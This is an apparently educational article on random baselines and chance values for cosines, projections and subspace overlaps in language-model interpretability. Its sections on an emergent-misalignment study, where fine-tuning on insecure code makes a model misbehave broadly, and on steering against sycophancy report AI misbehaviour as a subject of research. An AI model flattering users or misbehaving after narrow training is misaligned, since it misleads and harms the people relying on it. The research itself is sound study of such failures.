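# Random-direction and random-subspace baselines for measurements in neural network activation space

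## Directions and subspaces in activation space, and why a number needs a chance value

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. In much of the work on language models, researchers treat the numbers at one layer as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions and look for a direction in that space that represents a concept such as anger or honesty. They then report how closely two such directions align, how far an input lies along one of them, or how the model's text changes when they add one. A random baseline is the result of the same measurement on a direction or subspace with no connection to the concept, and it shows what value to expect by chance. That value depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a plane usually have a cosine larger than 0.1 in absolute value, but two random directions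 in a large language model's activation space almost never do.

### From activations to directions

A language model computes a list of d numbers, called an activation vector, at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. The d-dimensional space of all such vectors is the layer's activation space. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, researchers usually study the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Its width d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Three of the seven models in Srivastav's *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), including Llama-3.1-8B, have d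 = 4,096.

Single coordinates of this vector need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So researchers look for meaning in directions, which are unit vectors that may point anywhere in the space. The idea that networks represent concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025. They distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are.

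The strong form has counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, which does not fit on a line. Studying a concept like that requires a low-dimensional subspace, meaning all the vectors that can be formed by combining a few directions.

A model presumably has many more concepts to represent than it has dimensions. High-dimensional spaces allow this because they can hold enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions; *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can be exponential. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network used to recover these directions. It learns to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder assigns a coefficient to each dictionary direction,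 and its decoder multiplies the directions by their coefficients and adds them up. Training keeps most coefficients at zero and the sum close to the original activation.

### A contrastive direction worked by hand

A simpler method starts with a concept chosen in advance. The researcher collects two sets of inputs that differ in that concept, averages the activations over each set and subtracts one mean from the other. The result is commonly called a contrastive direction or a difference-in-means direction; *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) uses the second name. Each set can be as small as one prompt. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) used the pair "Love" and "Hate".

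Suppose d is 3. Two affectionate sentences give the activations (6, 0, 4) and (4, 0, 6), and two hostile ones give (0, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 0). The affectionate mean is (5, 0, 5) and the hostile mean is (1, 2, 1), so their difference is (4, −2, 4), which has length √(16 + 4 + 16) = 6. Dividing the difference by its length gives the direction u = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3).

Researchers make three kinds of measurement with such a vector. Geometric measurements compare it with other directions or subspaces. The cosine of two unit vectors is the sum of the products of their coordinates. It is 1 when the vectors coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite. If a second concept had the direction w = (0, 0.6, 0.8), its cosine with u would be (0 − 0.6 + 1.6)/3, or 0.33. The counterpart for subspaces is the overlap, the mean squared cosine of the principal angles (the successive smallest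 angles between the two subspaces). It runs from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 when one contains the other. Both quantities depend on how angles are defined, which papers rarely state. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that subtracting means requires no notion of angle, whereas a cosine does, and stretching some dimensions relative to others would change the cosine.

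A projection measures how much of an activation lies along a direction. Srivastav subtracts the mean activation μ from an activation h and then takes the component along u, which is (h − μ)·u. In the toy example, μ is (3, 1, 3). A new activation h = (6, 1, 3) differs from μ by (3, 0, 0), and its projection is 2, so u accounts for 4/9 of the squared length of the deviation. A random direction would account for 1/3 on average in three dimensions, and 1/4,096 in 4,096 dimensions.

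Causal measurements intervene on the model while it runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, giving h + αu. With α = 3, the toy activation moves to (8, 0, 5). *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at layer 40 of its model, at every token position, and uses α to set the strength and sign of the steering. Ablation removes the component along the direction. Srivastav's version subtracts the centred projection, here 2u, which leaves roughly (4.67, 1.67, 1.67). Some researchers skip the centring, which would make the ablation subtract 5.67u instead. A random control has to use the same version as the experiment.

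### What three dimensions get wrong

In three dimensions, the cosine of 0.33 between u and w is no evidence of a relationship, because the cosine of two random directions is larger than that in absolute value two times out of three. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.33 would be about 21 standard deviations from zero, the mean for random directions.

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) uses symmetry to derive the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions. A random direction is equally likely to point any way, so we can rotate the space until the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. That vector has length 1, so the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size.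 The exact distribution is also known, and the average absolute cosine is 0.64 in two dimensions, 0.5 in three and about 0.0125 in 4,096. The overlap between random subspaces also shrinks as the dimension grows. Two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line, so their overlap is at least 0.5, while two random planes in 4,096 dimensions have an average overlap of about 0.0005.

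A cosine that looks negligible may be well beyond chance. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a chance standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020 for its models, which have between 2,560 and 4,096 dimensions, and treats any cosine above 0.05 as more than three standard deviations from zero. That is correct for 4,096 dimensions, but for 2,560 dimensions 0.05 is only about two and a half standard deviations.

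The same arithmetic makes a cosine near zero very weak evidence of anything. According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues reported that the directions of causally separable concepts, which can vary independently, are orthogonal under a suitable inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objected that such orthogonality holds trivially in high-dimensional spaces. In the longer online version of *Intricacies*, nonsense concepts made of random words formed the same shapes as animal categories, and so did the embeddings of an untrained model.

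The researchers criticised in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* conceded, in a reply posted under it, that their original experiments had too few baselines, and they added several. In one, the vector from "animal" to "mammal" had a cosine near zero with the vector for "animal", but the cosine was no longer zero when a random concept replaced "animal". Lee and colleagues think this contrast, which seems to back the original finding, is largely trivial, and the algebra supports them. If a child vector c and a random parent r are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine of c − r with r is −1/√2, about −0.71, whatever the model has learned, because r appears in both vectors being compared. The reply also added a baseline with shuffled embeddings, to which this objection does not directly apply.

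Other routine procedures have their own chance values. Subtracting the common mean from three vectors leaves remainders that sum to zero. If the remainders have similar lengths, the angles between them are near 120°, as the collective-semantics paper notes, and a reader expecting 90° might mistake this for active opposition. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges how well a steering vector represents its data by the average cosine between the vector and the individual activation differences averaged to produce it. Because each difference contributes to the vector, even n unrelated differences of equal length give an expected value of roughly 1/√n in a high-dimensional space. For 25 pairs that is 0.2, well over ten times the chance value for two independent directions at d = 4,096.

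### Why a change in the output proves little

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction to a model's activations changes what the model writes. A causal measurement that finds such a change therefore doesn't show, on its own, that the chosen direction matters.

Researchers usually measure such changes with the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a model's next-token predictions, it is the sum over all tokens of p·ln(p/q), where p and q are a token's probabilities in the first and second runs. It is zero when the predictions are identical. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each in the first run, and 0.9 and 0.1 in the second, the divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The divergence doesn't show which tokens became more likely, so a push towards angry words and a push towards gibberish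 can produce the same value.

Almost any direction can change a model's output, partly because the added vectors are so large. Turner and colleagues' anger vector was effective at ten times the raw difference between "Anger" and "Calm", which made it nearly ten times as long as the activation it was added to. Because a transformer rescales its residual stream before each layer, they estimate that around 90% of the later layers' input came from the added vector. A random vector of that length would reduce the prompt's share just as much. Even at the length of the raw difference, a random vector changed GPT-2-XL's predictions more than the anger vector did, as measured by KL divergence.

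For small pushes, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a linear approximation to estimate that 86 to 94% of a random push falls in dimensions that have no effect on the output, and that the rest causes diffuse changes with no consistent theme. The approximation breaks down as the push grows. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle of weekdays in equal steps. The later layers barely responded near a real weekday but responded sharply between weekdays. Doubling a push can therefore much more than double its effect, so comparing a strong concept vector with a weak random one is nearly useless.

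### Null distributions, p-values and effect sizes

These cases lack a null distribution, which is the spread of values that a measurement takes when the claimed relation is absent. Researchers can sometimes derive it, as with random cosines. Otherwise, they simulate it by repeating the whole measurement on many random directions. The p-value is the share of the null distribution at least as extreme as the observed value. If 20 of 1,000 random directions raise the rate of angry completions at least as much as the anger vector does, p is about 0.02. This p-value describes how often directions from that particular null do as well, not the probability that the anger vector is meaningless.

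An effect size measures how large a difference is, in units that do not depend on the number of samples. It may be a plain difference in rates, or Cohen's d, which is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Srivastav uses Cohen's d to pick the axis that best separates two languages. Researchers need both the effect size and the p-value, because a small effect can still be very unlikely to arise by chance. For example, a cosine of 0.06 in 4,096 dimensions has a p-value of about 0.0001 against random directions, but the two vectors are more than 86° apart, and each accounts for less than half a percent of the other's squared length.

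A null can also come from phrases unrelated to the quantity being tested, instead of random vectors. Earlier work had found that adding a time of day to a sentence moves the weekday's activation slightly towards the neighbouring day, as if the circle of weekdays recorded continuous time. Gupta and colleagues measured this shift at no more than 6.3°, compared with 44 to 60° between adjacent days. They then tried phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", and got shifts of similar size. The time-of-day shifts did follow a systematic early-to-late pattern, so there may be a real effect, but their size is not evidence for it.

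### Uneven variance

The chance values so far assume that every orientation is equally likely, but in real activations some orientations are more likely than others. Covariance describes this unevenness. The variance of one dimension is its average squared deviation from its mean. The covariance of two dimensions is the average product of their deviations, which is positive when they tend to rise together. A d-by-d matrix of these variances and covariances summarises how the activations are spread. Its principal components are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, next most and so on.

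The cloud of activation vectors can be extremely elongated. In the model studied in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), two components held 94.3% of the variance at layer 12, and the first alone held 92.2%. That first component tracked little except the length of the vectors. Rescaling them all to length 1 reduced its share to 26.1%, which is still far from uniform for one axis out of thousands. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *The Geometry of Concepts* that the feature directions in SAE dictionaries are also spread unevenly, with variances that follow a power law, steepest in the middle layers.

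Comparing against uniformly random directions can mislead when a few dimensions hold much of the variance. For example, if one of 4,096 dimensions holds half of the total variance and the rest is spread evenly over the others, two unrelated vectors drawn from a Gaussian with those variances have an average absolute cosine of about 0.27. That is about 22 times the average for uniformly random directions, 0.0125. Contrastive directions are differences between averages of real activations, so they tend to point towards the same few high-variance dimensions whatever the concepts are. A cosine of 0.2 between two of them would be far above chance for uniformly random directions but ordinary for unrelated vectors from this Gaussian.

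Interventions have the same problem. The variance along the dominant dimension in that example is 2,048 times the average over all directions, and a uniformly random direction will almost always have only a small component along that dimension. If a contrastive direction has a larger effect than the random one, the reason may be the concept, or it may be that the contrastive direction lies where the model's activations vary most.

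## Choosing what the random baseline keeps the same

A good random baseline has every property of the tested direction or subspace that might explain the result, except the one in the claim. So a researcher has to write the claim down before choosing the baseline. For example, a contrastive direction might outperform random directions only because it lies where the activations vary most. To rule this out, the researcher needs random directions that favour the same high-variance dimensions.

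The same overlap can be far above chance or only slightly above it, depending on what the random baseline keeps the same. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared the directions in which different models' next-token predictions change most easily. The space has one dimension per word, so each direction assigns every word a shift in probability. Between model families, the subspaces spanned by the six leading directions overlapped by 0.698. Shuffling the words gave a chance value of 0.025. But two models that predict similar words tend to have large shifts on the same words, whatever else they share. When Picozzi kept the size of each word's shift and randomised the rest, the chance value rose to 0.636, leaving about 9% of the original overlap unexplained.

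The right baseline depends on the claim. A chance value of 0.025 is reasonable for the claim that the models' predictions are sensitive in similar ways, but the claim that the models share something beyond their similar word probabilities has to be tested against 0.636.

### The main families

| Baseline | What it keeps | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | The number of dimensions and, for steering, the vector's length | The result is larger than dimension alone would give |
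| Covariance-matched | The above, plus the uneven variance of the activations | The result is larger than uneven variance would give |
| Inside the top principal components | Membership of the high-variance subspace | The orientation within that subspace matters |
| Random-pair | Real activations, and the steps of subtracting and averaging them | The result needs this contrast, and not just any difference between real inputs |
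| Label-shuffled | The same examples and the same extraction procedure | The result depends on the labels |
| Unrelated real concepts | Everything typical of a concept direction | The result is specific to this concept |
| Untrained network | The architecture, the inputs and the whole measuring procedure | Training produced the result |

Isotropic baselines are the easiest to build, but they are usually the weakest test. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) drew random low-dimensional subspaces in a residual stream of about 4,000 dimensions and found a mean principal angle of 88.7°. Two real subspaces with a mean angle of 80° would be far below 88.7°, but so would many pairs of subspaces that merely share a few high-variance dimensions.

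A random-pair baseline should use inputs unrelated to the concept. *SteeringSafety* (2025) describes a procedure that pools the activations from both classes of a concept, pairs them at random without using the labels, and takes the difference within each pair to generate steering directions. These differences would make a poor baseline, because about half of the pairs in a balanced pool still differ in the concept.

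A result that holds against random directions can fail against directions with structure of their own, such as directions for other real concepts. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models with function vectors, which are directions meant to make a model carry out a particular task. In Qwen, the target task's vector had a normalised effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction of equal length. But three structured comparison directions had effects between 0.612 and 0.665, so the effect was not specific to the target task's vector. In Llama, the target vector had an effect of 0.824 and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.085, which supports the claim that the effect is specific to the target vector in that model.

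Using several baselines can rule out more than one explanation for a result. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared contrastive steering vectors with random directions of the same length, with label-shuffled directions, and with directions that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The steering vectors had an average gain of 0.124, while all three controls stayed near zero, so vector length, the extraction procedure and general disruption are unlikely to explain the gain. The comparison doesn't show that the model itself represents the behaviour only along that direction.

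### A persona subspace and its controls

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) includes an unusually full set of comparisons. Emergent misalignment is the finding that a language model trained further on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, may start to misbehave on unrelated questions. Nadaf proposes that the model already represents what kind of person is writing, and that the training draws on this representation. If so, the representation should look much the same whether the writer is discussing medicine or code.

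Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the writer as reckless and once after a prompt that described the writer as careful. Any difference in the response's activations therefore had to come from the prompts. Twelve prompt pairs and 24 layers gave 288 difference vectors for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. For each domain, Nadaf kept the four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream that best captured these differences.

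The persona subspaces of different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average. Random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space overlap by k/d on average, which here is 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The observed overlap is about 657 times that, which supports the claim that persona subspaces from different domains overlap far more than unrelated subspaces of the same size.

However, it is weak evidence about personas in particular. Nadaf used the same procedure to build control subspaces from contrasts in writing style, such as formal against casual, and from contrasts in topic. Style subspaces overlapped across domains by 0.801, about 1,025 times the isotropic value, and topic subspaces by 0.455, about 582 times. The procedure seems to give a ratio in the hundreds for any reasonably consistent contrast.

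The controls allow more specific claims. Nadaf pooled the subspaces of two contrasts, reassigned their labels at random, and counted how often the relabelled gap was at least as large as the real one. Persona exceeded topic with p = 0.0017, which supports the claim that persona contrasts are more consistent across domains than topic contrasts. That p-value looks too small, because there are only 70 ways to divide eight subspaces into two groups of four, so a complete count could not give a value below 1/70, or about 0.014. For persona over style, p was 0.9885, so the evidence does not support the broader claim that personas are more consistently represented than other attributes of a text.

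Nadaf explains that a style contrast will be consistent across domains whatever its relation to persona, because a formal register looks much the same in medicine as in code. Testing whether the persona subspace is really a style subspace therefore requires comparing the two directly. Nadaf merged the four domains into an eight-dimensional core for each contrast. The persona core overlapped with the style core by 0.182 and with the topic core by 0.097, both below the 0.30 limit that Nadaf had set in advance for calling persona a distinct object. Random relabelling rarely produced overlaps as low (p = 0.0149 and 0.0089, both about as small as 70 divisions allow).

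It is fair to say that most of the persona core lies outside the style core, but not that persona is independent of style, because their overlap of 0.182 is more than 100 times the isotropic value of 0.0016 for eight-dimensional subspaces. The isotropic baseline is weak, but it is enough to reject the claim that the two have no relation at all.

Nadaf also reports that persona overlaps with itself 2.8 times as much as with style, 0.513 against 0.182. This ratio is less persuasive, because the first overlap is between four-dimensional subspaces and the second is between eight-dimensional ones. Overlap is the average squared cosine over dimensions, so extra dimensions that match poorly lower it. The sum of the squared cosines is about 2.1 for persona with itself and 1.5 for persona with style, a ratio of only 1.4. It would be better to compare the four-dimensional persona and style subspaces.

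The same totals help address uneven variance. High-variance dimensions that tilt every contrastive direction toward themselves should appear in both the topic core and the persona core. But the squared cosines between those two cores add up to only about 0.8, so such dimensions probably can't account for most of the 2.1.

Processing steps can also raise the chance value. In another test, Nadaf compared how three separately trained misaligned models had shifted away from the original, after removing a component common to all three, and found a similarity of 0.90. The chance value was 0.014 without accounting for the removal. But the removal itself leaves the remainders correlated, so Nadaf put random weight changes through the same steps and got 0.11. The observed 0.90 is far above both values, but a similarity of 0.08 would have been mistaken for a real effect if compared only with 0.014.

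To test the causal claim, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout the harmful training. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random four-dimensional subspace left it at 27.5%. The random subspace matched the persona subspace in rank, layers and operation, but not in how much of the residual stream's activity it carried. The result therefore supports the claim that removing the persona subspace prevents misalignment and removing an arbitrary one does not, but it doesn't show whether removing another heavily used subspace would have worked as well.

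### Networks without training

An untrained network used as a baseline keeps the architecture and inputs the same but removes the effects of training. Xiao, Sui and Ruan (2026), in *Flag Varieties*, used one to study attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between token positions. Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small reads from a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream to compute its attention weights. The isotropic chance value for the overlap between two heads is therefore 64/768, or 0.083. In the trained model, the average overlap was 0.188, and all 12 layers were more than two standard deviations above chance. In a randomly initialised copy, the average was 0.083 and no layer was above chance.

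This is good evidence that training caused the excess overlap, but not that learning language did. Xiao and colleagues caution that a model trained on a simpler task might also show excess overlap. They also prove, for a simplified case, that weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours heads with identical query matrices, which would have little to do with language. Training the same architecture on a different task would help separate these explanations.

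The result for the untrained network was also predictable, because initialisation draws the weights independently from one distribution, which makes the heads' subspaces isotropic. The result mainly confirmed that the code matched the formula.

Even a network with random weights passes some of the text's structure on to its activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with random weights. A separate language model then wrote an explanation of what each learned direction responded to, and tested the explanation on further text. In many settings the explanations scored about as well as those for trained models, so a high score doesn't establish that the network learned the concept.

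Baselines with "random weights" differ in what they keep from the trained model. Heap and colleagues tried the models' original starting weights, fresh weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix, and fresh weights combined with the trained embeddings. On several measures the fresh weights resembled the trained model more closely than the starting weights did, perhaps because they preserved the size of the trained weights. Heap and colleagues also kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token occurred, and explanation scores fell to near chance. These scores seem to have depended more on each token having a consistent embedding than on training.

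One measure did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones: the range of tokens that directions responded to. In the trained networks, directions in later layers responded to a wider range than those in early layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random networks, directions in later layers mostly still responded to only one or a few tokens.

Some scores may not be comparable between networks. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that autoencoders from a random network beat those from the trained one on a test that removes some of their directions and measures how selectively this damages simple classifiers. But the classifiers were already less accurate on the random network, so *SAEBench* warns that the comparison may be misleading.

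### Whether a stricter baseline is always better

Weak baselines are easy to beat, and Nadaf's study provides a good argument for using the strictest one available. Nadaf measured whether the first training step on insecure code moves the model's weights towards misaligned answers. The cosine was 0.0192, thousands of times the value for a random direction, 0.0000029. But a step on harmless chat had a higher cosine, 0.0233. To isolate the effect of bad intent, Nadaf needed a much closer control, in which the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. The push towards misalignment was then weaker by about 7% of the push common to both datasets.

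A baseline can be too strict, however, if it keeps the structure that the claim is about. To measure this effect, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, took a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They compared it with three families of 320 random directions, all scaled to disturb the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount. The directions' cosines with the steering vector had a standard deviation of 0.014 for isotropic directions, 0.338 for directions inside the top eight principal components, and 0.577 for directions built from the same pairs as the steering vector but with randomised signs.

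The steering vector had a larger mean effect than every isotropic direction and every direction inside the principal components. But four sign-randomised directions had larger mean effects than the steering vector, enough for it to miss the significance threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. All four had cosines above 0.8 with the steering vector, so they were nearly copies of it. Luo and colleagues stress that the test is still valid, because its p-value depends on whether the signs are exchangeable. However, failing the test is poor evidence that the vector is unrelated to sycophancy.

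The principal-component baseline draws random directions from an eight-dimensional subspace. If a fraction f of the steering vector's squared length lies in that subspace, its cosines with these directions have a standard deviation of √(f/8). A standard deviation of 0.338 implies that f is about 0.91, so nearly all of the steering vector lies in the subspace. Beating this baseline supports the claim that the vector's orientation within the subspace matters, but it can't test whether the subspace as a whole is important for sycophancy, because every baseline direction lies in it too.

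In extreme cases, a covariance-matched baseline sets a threshold that almost no direction can exceed. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used this baseline to test whether directions lay inside a three-dimensional subspace built from moral concepts. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension held 59% of the variance, and most of the random directions pointed nearly along it. The 95th percentile of their projections onto the moral subspace was 0.92, where 1 is the maximum. In OLMo-3, where the highest-variance dimension held 1.4% of the variance, the 95th percentile was 0.26.

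A positive control, a case where the relation is already known to hold, can show that a baseline is too strict. At the token position that determines whether OLMo-3 refuses a request, Reblitz-Richardson projected held-out moral directions onto the moral subspace. They scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the random baseline's 95th percentile of 0.557. The activations at that position vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, so even random directions project strongly onto the subspace. Since known moral directions fail this test, another direction's failure is not evidence that it lies outside the moral subspace.

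## Computing chance values for cosines, projections and subspace overlaps

Isotropic baselines are a weak test, but a researcher can calculate them exactly without running the model. Their values depend only on the width of the activation space and the dimensions of the subspaces. The formulas also help find coding errors, because a simulation of random directions that does not match them almost certainly has a bug.

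### Drawing random directions and subspaces

Dividing a vector g of d independent standard normal numbers by its length ‖g‖ gives a uniformly random direction. The probability density of g is proportional to exp(−‖g‖²/2), which depends on g's length but not its direction, so every direction is equally likely.

Any other rotationally symmetric distribution gives the same distribution of directions after normalisation, as Bar and Wells (2021) note in *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry*. But only the normal distribution is rotationally symmetric with independent coordinates, so replacing it with another random-number function is risky. For example, if the coordinates are uniform between 0 and 1, they are all positive, and two such vectors have a cosine of about 0.75 in high dimensions.

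One way to draw a random k-dimensional subspace is to apply a QR decomposition to a d-by-k matrix of independent standard normal numbers. This factors the matrix into a triangular matrix R and a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Johnstone (2008), in *Multivariate Analysis and Jacobi Ensembles*, describes the span of a Gaussian matrix as a standard way to draw uniformly from all k-dimensional subspaces. Some software flips the signs of columns of Q, but this doesn't change the subspace.

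Only one side of the comparison has to be random, provided the baseline is isotropic. Suppose A is a measured subspace and B is a uniformly random one. Rotating the space so that A lies along the first few axes leaves B uniformly random, so the distribution of the angles between A and B does not depend on A's orientation.

### The cosine of two directions

By symmetry, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one has the same distribution as the random direction's first coordinate, g₁/‖g‖. The cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

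The squared cosine is g₁²/(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²), one squared normal variable divided by the sum of itself and d − 1 others. A ratio of this form has a Beta distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1 and has two shape parameters. Here the parameters are 1/2, for the one squared term in the numerator, and (d − 1)/2, for the d − 1 other terms in the denominator.

The cosine c between two random directions in d dimensions has a density proportional to (1 − c²)^((d−3)/2). In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so all cosines between −1 and 1 are equally likely. In 4,096 dimensions the exponent is 2,046.5, and the density is almost exactly a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1/64, or 0.0156. About 95% of random cosines lie within 0.031 of zero and 99.9% within 0.051.

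The normal approximation is less accurate in small spaces, which matters when a researcher has compressed the activations to a few dozen dimensions. Bar and Wells use the Beta distribution to calculate the threshold that random pairs of vectors with 70 coordinates should cross about once in 100,000 times. The threshold is an angle of about 60°, or a cosine of 0.5. The normal approximation overestimates the probability of crossing it by a factor of about three.

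Squared cosines between random directions are also heavily skewed. In 4,096 dimensions their mean is 0.00024, but half of them are below 0.00011, and about one in twenty exceeds 0.00094, almost four times the mean. Comparing a squared cosine only with the mean can therefore make an ordinary value look unusual.

### Projection onto a subspace

We can also measure the share of a direction's squared length that lies in a k-dimensional subspace, such as the share of a steering vector's squared length that lies in the span of 50 known concept directions. For a random unit vector in d dimensions, this share averages k/d. If we rotate the space so that the subspace lies along the first k axes, the share is the sum of the vector's first k squared coordinates, each of which averages 1/d.

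The distribution is again Beta, now with parameters k/2 and (d − k)/2. Bar and Wells state this as a theorem and credit it to Frankl and Maehara. The variance is 2k(d − k)/(d²(d + 2)), so when k is much smaller than d, the standard deviation is about √(2/k) times the mean.

For k = 50 and d = 4,096, the mean share of a random direction's squared length in the subspace is 50/4,096, or 1.22%, with a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points. About 95% of random directions have a share between 0.8% and 1.7%. A steering vector with 5% of its squared length in the subspace would be far above chance.

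Some researchers report the length of the projection instead of its square. This length is the cosine of the angle between the direction and the subspace, and its chance value is about √(k/d), which is 0.11 in this example. A reader who compares a length of 0.11 with k/d would wrongly conclude that it is nine times the chance value.

*GCPO* (2026) proves the formula for the mean by another method that also covers more complicated measurements. Let u be the random direction and P the matrix that projects onto the subspace. The share is uᵀPu, which equals the trace of Puuᵀ (the sum of its diagonal entries). By symmetry, the average of uuᵀ is the identity matrix divided by d. The average share is therefore the trace of P divided by d, and the trace of P is the dimension of the subspace.

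*GCPO* applies this to changes in a weight matrix during reinforcement learning. It treats the change as a vector and measures the share that involves either of two k-dimensional subspaces, one for the matrix's inputs and one for its outputs. The part outside both has (d_out − k)(d_in − k) dimensions out of d_out·d_in, so the chance value is 1 − (d_out − k)(d_in − k)/(d_out·d_in). For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and k = 50, this is 2.4%, almost twice k/d. Using k/d as the baseline would therefore make a random update appear to favour these subspaces.

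The proof uses only the average of uuᵀ, so a faulty sampler can also give the right mean. For example, picking one of the d coordinate axes at random gives an average share of k/d for every subspace, but if the subspace is spanned by coordinate axes, each share is 0 or 1. A test of the code should therefore check the standard deviation as well as the mean.

### Principal angles between two subspaces

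Two subspaces have several angles between them, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left.

The principal angles can be computed directly, because their cosines are the singular values of AᵀB. Here A is a d-by-m matrix whose columns are an orthonormal basis of the first subspace, and B is the corresponding d-by-n matrix for the second. Any unit vector in the first subspace is Ax for some unit vector x, and any unit vector in the second is By for some unit vector y, so their cosine is xᵀ(AᵀB)y. The largest value of this expression is, by definition, the largest singular value of AᵀB. Each later singular value is the largest cosine possible when x and y are orthogonal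 to those already chosen.

The individual entries of AᵀB are not enough to measure overlap, because they depend on the bases chosen for the subspaces. Suppose that, in four dimensions, the first subspace is the plane of the first two axes, and the second has the basis vectors (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Then AᵀB has a single non-zero entry, 0.8, and the principal cosines are 0.8 and 0. If we replace the second basis with the sum and difference of its vectors, each divided by √2, the plane stays the same, but AᵀB now has two non-zero entries, both about 0.57. Its singular values are still 0.8 and 0, and its squared entries still add up to 0.64.

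That total is useful because it equals the sum of the squared cosines for any choice of bases. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) use this sum to compare attention heads in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They note that when vectors from the same orthonormal set span both subspaces, the sum counts the vectors the subspaces have in common. In general, the sum doesn't count shared directions, since four squared cosines of 0.5 also add up to 2 even though the subspaces share no direction.

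### The expected overlap

The chance value of the sum follows from the result for a single direction. The squared entries in each column of AᵀB add up to the share of the corresponding basis vector of B that lies in the first subspace. If B is random, each of its n basis vectors is a uniformly random direction, so this share averages m/d and the expected sum is mn/d. The basis vectors are not independent, because they have to be perpendicular, but the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent.

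Subspace overlap is the mean squared cosine of the principal angles, which is the sum of the squared cosines divided by the number of angles, min(m, n). The expected overlap is therefore max(m, n)/d. For two subspaces of equal dimension k, it is k/d, the same as for a single direction and one k-dimensional subspace.

When two random subspaces have different dimensions and the sum is divided by the smaller one, the expected overlap is the larger dimension divided by the dimension of the full space. For a 4-dimensional and a 50-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space, this is 50/4,096, or 0.012. Dividing the sum by the larger dimension instead gives 4/4,096, or 0.001. Papers use different divisors, so a reader has to check which one a paper uses before applying either formula.

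*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) divides by the smaller dimension and describes subspaces that score 1 as identical. They are identical only if their dimensions are equal. Otherwise, a score of 1 means that the larger subspace contains the smaller one, which is easier to achieve as the larger one's dimension grows.

The overlap between random subspaces varies little around its mean. The variance of the sum of squared cosines is 2mn(d − m)(d − n)/(d²(d − 1)(d + 2)), which reduces to the earlier formula when m is 1. Each attention head in GPT-2 small uses 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space. For two random subspaces of that size, the sum has a mean of 64²/768, or 5.33, and a standard deviation of 0.11.

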